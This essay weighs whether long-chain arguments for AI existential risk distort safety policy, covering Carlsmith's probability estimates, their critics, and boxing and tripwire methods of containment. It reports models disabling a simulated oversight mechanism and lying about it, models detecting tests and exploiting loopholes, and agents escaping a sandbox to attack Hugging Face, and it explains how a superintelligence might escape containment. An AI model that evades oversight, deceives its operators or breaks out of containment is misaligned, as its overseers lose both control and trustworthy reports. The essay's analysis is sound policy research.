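# Do long-chain arguments for AI existential risk lead to worse safety policy?

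## What the criticism claims and how to test it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether artificial intelligence (AI) poses one, and since 2023 the debate has spread to legislatures, summits and AI companies. Critics say the debate draws safety policy towards remote scenarios and away from ordinary security work and the people AI is already harming. Defenders answer that if policymakers wait for a catastrophe before acting, they will act too late.

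*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the most familiar long-chain argument in five steps. First, people cannot say exactly what they want a machine to do, just as King Midas could not when he wished for gold. Second, whatever its goal, the machine will tend to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Third, an AI that can improve its own design may do so repeatedly and soon become more intelligent than any human. Fourth, when people notice that it is doing something they never intended and try to shut it down or change its goal, it resists. Fifth, it is by then intelligent enough to foresee what they will do, and they fail to stop it. The argument is called long-chain because its conclusion depends on several uncertain steps, most of which nobody has yet observed, and each added step lowers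 the odds that all of them hold.

An argument from an observed failure, by contrast, is short, and investigators can check the facts it starts from. For example, in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, after escaping a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* and TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). The conclusion is that the next test of that kind needs stronger isolation. But such arguments help prevent a repeat of what went wrong and offer little protection against kinds of failure nobody has seen.

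An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Containment covers all the limits on what an AI system can reach, including sandboxes, network restrictions, access rights and shutdown, and is supposed to work whatever the system's aims are. Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

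Writers use "existential risk" and "loss of control" in different senses. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential risk" for extinction, since most of the current debate is about that, while the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. "Loss of control" can mean that an AI system acts outside its operators' limits in ways they do not promptly stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, uses the term for a much worse situation, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Evidence that a system has acted outside its operators' limits is not yet evidence of this more severe loss of control.

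Present harms are harms that AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination, unsafe chatbots and surveillance. They have the advantage of having been observed, though not necessarily measured well. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Three claims that travel together

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, sets out the academic version of the criticism in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article subtitled "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The argument goes back to a white paper of May 2024, which the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this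 paper* (2024) summarises as an attack on three connected fallacies: that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's, that machines would have human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior powers of calculation would give machines power over the world.

Of the five steps above, the charge of anthropomorphism applies to the one about self-preservation, and the doubt about calculation applies to the last, in which intelligence alone wins the contest. Both steps are fair to question, but the argument fails only if it needs the notions that Mueller rejects. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that a severe loss of control would require, including long-range planning, deception, evading oversight and self-copying. They define each by a system's observable outputs and effects, with no assumption about an inner life. A program could disable its monitor because the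 monitor prevents a high score, without wanting anything in the human sense.

They also describe laboratory experiments in which researchers gave models a goal to reach "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The instruction explains some of that behaviour, and models that behave this way in experiments typically make basic mistakes or reveal what they are doing. Still, these are observations of what the models did, and the charge of anthropomorphism does not refute them.

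All of this bears on whether the argument is sound. Mueller's subtitle goes further. If the idea of AGI "distorts and distracts" governance, then it has changed what decision-makers do, and changed it for the worse. So the criticism contains three claims:

1. The long-chain argument is unsound.
2. The argument changes what decision-makers do.
3. The change makes policy worse.

Critics often offer evidence for one of these as if it served for all, and it does not.

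An argument can be unsound without affecting policy. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* claimed that doomsday talk fuels a race among nations to develop AI, which benefits technology companies. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted investors and the faster development that followed made more people worry. If they are right, the takeover argument did not produce the boom, even if every step in it is wrong.

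An argument's influence doesn't prove that it is sound or that it does harm. A government that believes a correct argument may still ban the wrong thing, or conclude that it must build the dangerous system before a rival does. A mistaken argument could also lead a company to secure its models well enough that ordinary thieves can't steal them.

The claim that the change makes policy worse can be read as history, which presupposes that the change took place, or as a warning about what would follow if governments took the argument to heart. The warning can be true even if no government ever does, and even if the argument is sound. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the claim as a warning in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 magazine essay by four AI researchers. If extinction by AI is really plausible, they ask, why not bomb data centres and outlaw the chips? They expect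 most AI researchers to recoil, and take this as a sign that those researchers do not believe in the danger. That inference is weak, since a person can believe in a danger and think bombing is a terrible answer to it. The example still works well enough as an illustration of how bad a policy the argument might inspire.

Both sides have a stake in the debate. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

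### The reply that evidence may come too late

Societies usually learn safety from accidents. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and build the next one more safely. A society cannot learn this way from an event that destroys it. As Swoboda and colleagues put it, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in virtually every field. If so, a rule that regulators must wait for observed harm would prevent them from acting until it was too late.

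Bengio and colleagues give a more cautious, official version, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change fast, but evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed, but acting early may entrench measures that do not work or cause harm. People who quote the dilemma in favour of early action tend to mention only the risk of waiting.

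Richards and colleagues reply that before an AI could dispense with humanity, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and cable laying, or give machines control of weapons of mass destruction. Each of these developments would be visible and would be what they call a checkpoint, a moment when people could see the hypothetical danger becoming real and step in. On this view, there is no need to prioritize extinction risk in advance, because the warning signs will come first.

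Swoboda and colleagues accept that checkpoints exist but dispute where they are. They think checkpoints after a superintelligence is created, such as refusing it resources or shutting it down, are worth little, because it could raise money on financial markets or persuade people to help it. That leaves the earlier checkpoints, on which there is much less agreement. Their reply also relies on the premise in question, that a superintelligence would be as capable as it is defined to be.

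The disagreement therefore comes down to whether clear warning will precede the point of no return, and there is some evidence on this. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. This is a problem for policies that rely on checkpoints, because a checkpoint only helps if people can tell when it has been reached. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for a severe loss of control. They also noted that the length of task an agent could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a finding that a link in the argument is missing will not stay reliable for long.

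The reply shows that the absence of a catastrophe settles little, but not that regulators must act without evidence. They can look for evidence about individual links long before the chain is complete, and that evidence need not consist of injuries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report on how the state should govern the most advanced models, draws on historical analysis, modelling and simulation as well as empirical research. The reply also does not establish which measure to adopt. Someone who is fully persuaded that waiting is dangerous still has to show that a particular law or safeguard would help.

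### Asking whether policy got worse

"Worse" can mean several things. In the plainest sense, a policy is worse if it prevents less harm with the same resources. Most talk of distraction is about this sense. Richards and colleagues explain that distraction happens because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and money spent on one problem is not available for another. Displacement occurs when a safety measure or a problem loses money, attention or legal priority because another gained it.

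A policy can also be worse because its protection fails when people need it. For example, a rule that relies on testing a model before release could fail if the model can recognise the test. Some policies also increase the risk they are meant to reduce. The arms race that *Nature* feared would be an example if warnings about dangerous AI led governments to build it faster.

These standards can conflict. A costly precaution against a rare disaster looks wasteful in every year without the disaster, but whether it was a mistake depends on how likely the disaster was, which is what the parties dispute. Some measures avoid this dispute because they are robust, meaning they are worth taking across a wide range of estimates of existential risk.

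Four questions, put to any particular decision, make the criticism testable:

1. Did the people who decided rely on the long argument?
2. Which measure gained, and which lost?
3. Would observed facts alone have recommended the same choice?
4. What followed, and what else could explain it?

Reliance on these arguments is hard to establish because officials may invoke extinction in a speech but act for reasons of trade, or act from fear of extinction without mentioning it. Belief in AGI also influences politics through hope for its benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* urges policymakers to distrust industry-backed proposals that treat AGI as necessarily in the public interest. A subsidy granted in the hope of those benefits may well be bad policy, but an argument about AI takeover did not cause it. The best evidence of reliance is what decision-makers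 wrote and said about their reasons at the time, and what they changed when someone objected.

To show displacement, a critic has to identify what was displaced. Richards and colleagues suggest that limits on the open release of models, adopted to stop a rogue AI, might obstruct rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. This explains how displacement could happen, but the critic still needs an example of it happening. Swoboda and colleagues object that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that concern about one AI risk may increase concern about others. A rise in one budget is therefore not enough to show displacement, and the critic must also find a budget that fell and connect the two.

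The question about observed facts helps avoid blaming or crediting the long argument for a choice that people would have made without it. Containment is an example. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Restricting an agent's access and permissions removes much of the opportunity, whatever the agent's abilities and propensities, and experience with buggy or hijacked software already gives operators a reason to do it. The long argument may then have affected little more than the timing or strictness of the restriction. Only facts available at the time of the decision count. A failure in 2026 can show that the fear behind a 2023 decision was well founded, but the decision still wasn't based on observing that failure.

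Outcomes are the hardest evidence to interpret. Investment, elections, commercial rivalry and the release of a popular product all affect policy at the same time as any argument does, and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. Even a good outcome is ambiguous when the policy is a precaution, because one would expect a year without a disaster whether the precaution worked or there was nothing to prevent.

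## A six-step argument and what its probability can tell policymakers

How much a government should spend on preventing an unprecedented disaster depends partly on how likely the disaster is. The best-known estimate of the probability of AI takeover is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six steps, estimated how likely each was by 2070, and multiplied those probabilities.

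The six steps concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. This argument relies less on runaway self-improvement than the familiar five-step one does. It also doesn't require a single machine to outwit everybody, because many systems could cause the damage together.

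| Step, by 2070 | 2021 estimate, if the earlier steps hold | Chance that all steps so far hold | A more worried estimate | Chance that all steps so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 60% | 43% |
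| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 80% | 35% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 21% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 20% |

Carlsmith had some doubts about step two because he thought collections of narrow tools might do most of what people want from AI, without systems that plan. At step three, he was unsure how hard it would be to build systems that behave safely in practice, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. At step four, he expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten people into caution, though he was pessimistic about international cooperation. He gave step five only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane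 Katrina, is still far short of humans losing control.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip a step, such as when somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gave no new figures for the steps, so a policymaker could not tell which step he had become more worried about.

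The total is sensitive to modest changes in the estimates. The last two columns raise each of the first five estimates by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the total almost quadruples, to about 20%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central figure moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Why each step assumes the ones before it

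The 65% at step four is not the chance that AI systems will do $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. It is the chance that they will if the first three steps have already happened. Probability theory requires this. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Forgetting the condition can lead to a large error. Suppose, for simplicity, that no step can happen without the earlier ones. The third column then gives the overall chance of each step, from 65% down to 5.1%. Multiplying those figures together gives only about 1 in 38,000, because this counts the doubt about step one six times, the doubt about step two five times, and so on.

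Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, says that even people who know the rule find it hard to follow. In 2016 he described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

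Yudkowsky blames three habits. People judge the later steps by the world they expect instead of the surprising world in which the earlier steps came true. They avoid high probabilities like 95%, so each extra step lowers the total. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome.

Carlsmith had anticipated all three. He made every estimate conditional and called his total a lower bound because other routes exist. To check whether the number of steps affected the answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent. The problem of imagining the surprising world is harder to fix. Step five assumes that people have already built systems they could not align, released them anyway and suffered enormous losses. His 40% for this step could be too low if a civilisation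 that has failed so often would fail again, or too high if losses on that scale would finally make governments act.

Calling the method a fallacy goes too far. Jeff Kaufman had used it to estimate the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky cited that estimate as an egregious case. Kaufman replied beneath Yudkowsky's post that his figures were conditional and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called this a reasoning trap. In the same discussion, a former participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time. Silver's mistake shows that the inputs can be bad, but not that leaving out the steps would produce a better guess.

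### Many roads to disaster, or many to survival

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the three-premise version and reached a much higher probability than Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The two men differ most on the last premise, that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humanity, which Carlsmith put at 20%.

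Soares thinks people face a harder task than an AI indifferent to humanity would. People would have to do something quite specific, which is to use an AI to stop every other dangerous AI while keeping the future in good hands. The indifferent AI would have many cruder options. His example is a swarm of microscopic machines that spreads unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kills everyone at once. He therefore thinks a long list of things must all go right for humanity to survive.

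Carlsmith answered that new technologies usually start out poor and improve gradually, as aircraft did, which would give people time to respond. He also found it harder to explain how a takeover would happen without exotic weapons and almost unlimited hacking. This second point exposes a weakness in the claim that there are many routes to takeover. Additional routes raise the total probability only to the extent that they are independent, and most of the routes Soares describes depend on a system so good at science or hacking that nobody can counter what it designs. If no such system appears, or if defenders have comparable ones, most of those routes fail together.

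Three philosophers turned the whole question round. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and find four main possibilities:

1. Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
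4. It arrives with destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is lost only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000, and at 10% each, it rises to about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is unreasonable because each faces serious obstacles. For example, a ban would require every country to give up something it wants, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

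This arrangement makes optimists state what they expect to prevent disaster, which critics of doom stories rarely have to do. But it still has the problem with multiplying, because the probability of disaster is still a product of several factors, and anyone who thinks of a fifth way to survive will lower it. The 6.25% figure also doesn't confirm Carlsmith's 5%, because the philosophers consider a few thousand years and include terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070 and counted only systems that seek power themselves.

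*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) also shows that a 50% guess for each layer is less neutral than it sounds. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, much of oversight may fail with it. Suppose half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment. The chance that oversight works once alignment has failed then drops from 50% to 25%, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. But there may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If there are four, each with a 50% chance of working, the original 6.25% falls to 0.39%. Estimates that start from the same 50% guesses can therefore differ by a factor of more than twenty.

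### The case for a lower number

Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, accepts Carlsmith's steps but objects to using a single figure for each. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a modified list, assuming somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying together one randomly chosen answer for each step. The risk was below 3% in about half the simulations and 50% or more in about one in twenty. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulations, an average that small values pull down sharply.

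The simulations show that one very low probability makes the whole product low, which a single estimate hides. No later step can make up for it, because even a step that is certain only multiplies the result by one. So people who are unsure about every step should expect the risk to be either quite small or alarmingly large.

The 1.6% is the wrong number to use for a decision, though. A minister who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30% faces about a 15% chance of disaster, the ordinary average. The geometric mean is about 2%, and somebody who offered bets at those odds would lose money. In Bates's simulations, too, the ordinary average was much higher than the geometric mean.

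Mixing different people's answers can also distort the results. Suppose one respondent gives every step 90% and another gives every step 10%. The first believes the total risk is 53% and the second believes it is about 1 in a million, so their average is roughly 27%. If their answers are combined at random, step by step, the average falls to 1.6%, because 62 of the 64 possible combinations mix the two views into one that neither respondent holds. Mixing probably had little effect on the ordinary average in Bates's survey, since respondents who estimated the whole risk directly averaged 23.2%, not far from 18.7%. But it may well have exaggerated the number of very safe worlds.

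Bates does not claim that a low risk is negligible, and compares it to a doctor's warning that donating bone marrow to a stranger carries a 1.6% chance of death. The essay's most practical result is that, setting aside deliberate misuse, the answers that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones were about whether people could still contain a misbehaving system once it had gained some power. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that containment would fail at 76%, against 57% for the whole group, and this accounted for nearly all of the difference between their overall risk estimates.

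The philosopher David Thorstad instead challenges instrumental convergence, which provides much of the support for steps three and four. This is the idea that power helps with almost any goal and that a wide range of agents will therefore seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that defenders of the idea tend to conflate: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. Neither of the first two claims establishes the next. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

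The usual evidence that machines would lack such scruples comes from very simple systems. One program, rewarded when it could see few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad doubts that a model trained on nearly all of human knowledge would behave so crudely. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

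Thorstad is right that something can be useful for many goals without being worth overthrowing humanity for. But GPT-4o's answer is poor evidence that models would behave well, because a model can describe good conduct and then act differently, and some models have disabled a simulated monitor in laboratory experiments. Thorstad may also be asking for more than the argument needs. Carlsmith requires only that some deployed systems seek power and that their combined effect is to disempower humanity, not that a wide range of agents want world domination. A critic persuaded by Thorstad might halve the probabilities of steps three and four, which would cut Carlsmith's 5% to about 1.3%. Few governments would ignore even that risk if they trusted the figure.

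### Optimists need long arguments too

Optimistic arguments about AI's risks can have nearly as many premises as pessimistic ones, although critics of long chains sometimes write as if only pessimists used them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract guests' arguments about AI's risks from the Lex Fridman podcast, and counted the premises, including unstated ones. The median argument had five premises. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 on average, optimistic ones on 5.47 and neutral ones on 5.33. After controlling for topic, profession, gender and date, the gap between pessimists and neutral speakers remained, but it was less than half a premise.

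These figures cover every kind of AI risk the guests discussed, including jobs and companionship. About two in five of the premises were claims about present facts, so counting premises is not the same as counting uncertain steps. The count also doesn't measure how fragile an argument is. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued on the programme that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Part of the argument was a forecast that everyone will have a personal AI assistant that is at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them and works like a spam filter. LeCun reached the conclusion by three separate routes, so it could survive the failure of one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee lasting control of a superintelligence, made a single argument that needs all its parts.

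LeCun's forecast about assistants is as untested as most of Carlsmith's steps. So the length of the takeover argument is a reason to examine its steps, but not a reason to treat "everything will probably be fine" as the short, safe assumption. Koçak and colleagues compared opposing arguments about existential risk and found that the speakers disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, so evidence could in principle narrow a dispute like theirs.

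### Whether governments should use the number

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters lack the evidence to justify these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in history resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgement, which is the only one left for forecasters of AI extinction.

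Personal judgements on this question vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran late in 2022, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

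Policymakers cannot rely on a good track record to decide whose estimates of rare dangers to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which was better. Someone could therefore overstate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who make these estimates lean towards alarm, since those who already worry about AI are the most likely to study its risks. Carlsmith had said something similar about himself and his friends.

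Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a matter of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that if a government restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open-weight models, it owes them an explanation that does not depend on a hunch they could reasonably reject.

Some forecasters have replied that people who refuse to give numbers are still guessing. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but people will interpret the word differently. Numbers also let others see when opinion shifts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimated probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion began. Published commentary over the same period varied widely.

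The Ukraine example supports a narrower claim than its defenders want, because that question had plenty of precedents and was settled within months. Forecasts of extinction have neither advantage, but some of Carlsmith's steps come closer. People can forecast whether AI agents will do a month's work unaided by a certain date, or whether the next serious incident will lead a developer to restrict access, and then check the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are strong against an overall probability of doom but much weaker against forecasts like these.

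A second reply is that if the estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, a low one deserves no more trust than a high one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that nobody can be confident superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. With so much at stake, some caution makes sense under that uncertainty.

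That is a good answer to anyone who treats an unproven risk as zero risk. It supports research and precautions that require little sacrifice. It can't help policymakers choose between precautions that require a lot, because the effects of those are uncertain too. Grossi describes how a precaution could backfire. In this scenario, an AI accident frightens governments into stopping research, but powerful AI still arrives, more slowly and largely by improving itself. By then, the methods for overseeing it are out of date.

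### Which links have grown stronger

Forecasts of the individual steps are more useful than the total, so it matters which have changed since 2021. The probability of the first step has risen most, because the tasks that AI agents can complete have grown longer so quickly. With more than four decades left until 2070, a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems Carlsmith describes by then now looks much too high.

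The second step is also stronger. Carlsmith's main doubt was whether planning would be useful enough for companies to want it, and companies are now building agents and running hundreds of them.

Evidence on step three is suggestive but incomplete. Models have become better at recognising tests, so a badly aligned system is more likely to look fit for release, but this doesn't show that a well-aligned one is much harder to build.

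Agents have acted outside their operators' limits on real computers, most visibly in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. These incidents bear on step four, but that step requires unintended power-seeking and more than $1 trillion of damage, and nothing of that size has happened. Step five remains untested. Step six is mostly a judgement about what makes the future valuable, so no incident could confirm it.

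If the first two steps, where progress is easiest to see, were certain and the others stayed where Carlsmith put them in 2021, his total would rise only from 5% to about 10%. Any further increase would depend on alignment, the scale of accidents and whether people can recover from them. Those estimates might rise too, though, since faster progress leaves less time to solve the alignment problem. Soares would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070.

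### Choosing measures when the estimates disagree

A policymaker does not always need to multiply the probabilities of all six steps. A rehearsed procedure for finding misbehaving agents across many data centres and cutting them off is useful if the first four steps hold, whether or not the damage would have gone on to disempower anyone. On Carlsmith's first figures, the chance that those four steps hold is about 13.5%. Many people would accept a worldwide halt to AI development lasting decades only if it prevented an existential catastrophe. By that standard, the halt is needed only if all six steps hold, which has a chance of about 5%.

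Those are the chances that each measure will be needed, not that it will work. Suppose the procedure would save just 1% of a $1 trillion loss, or $10 billion. Without the discount that economists apply to distant benefits, its expected value is $1.35 billion on Carlsmith's figures and $100 million for a sceptic who thinks the chance of reaching step four is only 1%. If the procedure cost $50 million, both should want it, and so should anyone who puts that chance above 0.5%. They would not have to agree about extinction. A measure is robust when it is worth its cost across a wide range of estimates, and the break-even point shows how wide that range is.

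The halt has no such overlap. In Cappelen and colleagues' examples, the strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of more than 6,000, so a policy that is obviously worth it to one will look absurd to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is strongest here, because the decision would depend almost entirely on the probability estimate.

Some ordinary security measures do not even need step four, since restricting what an agent can reach also guards against bugs and hijacking.

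A measure can still fail to be robust if it helps in one future and does harm in another. According to Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the choice between control and distribution is a particularly clear case. A government that fears misuse or takeover may restrict the best models to itself and a few trusted companies, but the danger that a few people will gain too much power calls for wide access and more openness about what governments and laboratories do with AI. Changing the estimate of one danger does not resolve the conflict, because the other danger remains.

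The theory of survival stories leads to a more disturbing example. If humanity's best hope is a ban, and only a frightening accident would bring one about, then safety work that prevents accidents could make survival less likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards to licensing models beforehand, since licensing would prevent more accidents. They add that preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and would spare people the harm it would have done. Even so, this is a clear example of what critics of long chains fear. A regulator who followed the reasoning would give up protection against a foreseeable accident in the hope of a political reaction that might never come, or that might produce a ban that doesn't last.

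## The argument that no container can hold a superintelligence

People who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction should still be able to agree on containment as a precaution. Yet several of the best-known writers on existential risk have argued that no container could hold a superintelligence. If companies or governments concluded from this that containment is wasted effort, they would be letting a remote scenario persuade them to drop a protection they need now.

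The argument goes like this:

1. Sooner or later, somebody will build an AI far more capable than people.
2. It will have a reason to leave any container, because more resources help with almost any goal.
3. Every container has flaws, and a useful one also needs an opening through which people can ask questions and read answers.
4. A system that capable will find a flaw or talk somebody into letting it out.
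5. Containment will therefore fail when people most need it, and until then it will give them false comfort.
6. Effort should go into the system's aims instead.

Nearly all of this is prediction. Only the last link is advice about what to do today, and most of the people who developed the argument either qualified that advice or did not give it.

### What the writers recommended

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether researchers could develop AI inside a simulated world that nothing could escape. He called this a "leakproof singularity", the singularity being a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. He concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the simulated world to get any use from it, and what they observe affects them. A system that understood human psychology could act in ways that led its observers to release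 it. Since it could learn that psychology from human writing, its makers would also have to keep information about people from getting in. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because they are trained on enormous quantities of human writing.

Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but he still recommended keeping early systems in simulated worlds. Researchers might be able to study the systems there for a while without giving them any control over the real world, and he considered this almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body. The researchers could open the container in stages if they liked what they saw, and slow the simulation down or leave the system isolated if they didn't.

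Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a simpler container in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Their "oracle" would affect the world only by answering questions. They found problems with many ways of controlling it and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the usual vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Capability control, which includes containment, limits what a system can do, while motivation selection shapes what it tries to do. John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes the book's four kinds of capability control.

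Boxing isolates the system physically or restricts the information that passes in and out. Bostrom worried that physical boxes could leak in ways nobody had considered. For example, a computer might send radio signals by moving electrons in its processor, so the box would need a metal enclosure to block them. Under the most extreme limit on information, the system would receive typed questions and could answer only yes or no.

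Stunting means giving the system slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. A system that is stunted too little may overcome the handicap, while too much stunting turns it into ordinary software. Tripwires shut the project down if they detect an attempt to break out, a worrying new ability or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing.

The remaining method is to give the AI an incentive to cooperate. In one version, the AI's final goal is to receive secret number sequences, which its operators hand over one at a time. The first sequence provides 99% of all the value the AI could ever obtain, the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. At any moment, everything beyond the next sequence is worth only 1% of what is left. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI does better by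 cooperating. The safeguard therefore does not have to catch every attempt. Bostrom doubted that the scheme would work, because the AI might stop trusting the people who held the sequences and take dangerous precautions against them. The scheme also depends on motivation selection, since developers must give the AI exactly this goal.

Bostrom thought tripwires could be useful during development, especially alongside other methods. *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading group's guide to his book *Superintelligence*, says the book considers which set of methods suits the situation. For example, developers could box a system that also has no wish to get out. The previous part of the guide, *Superintelligence 13*, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for a better solution.

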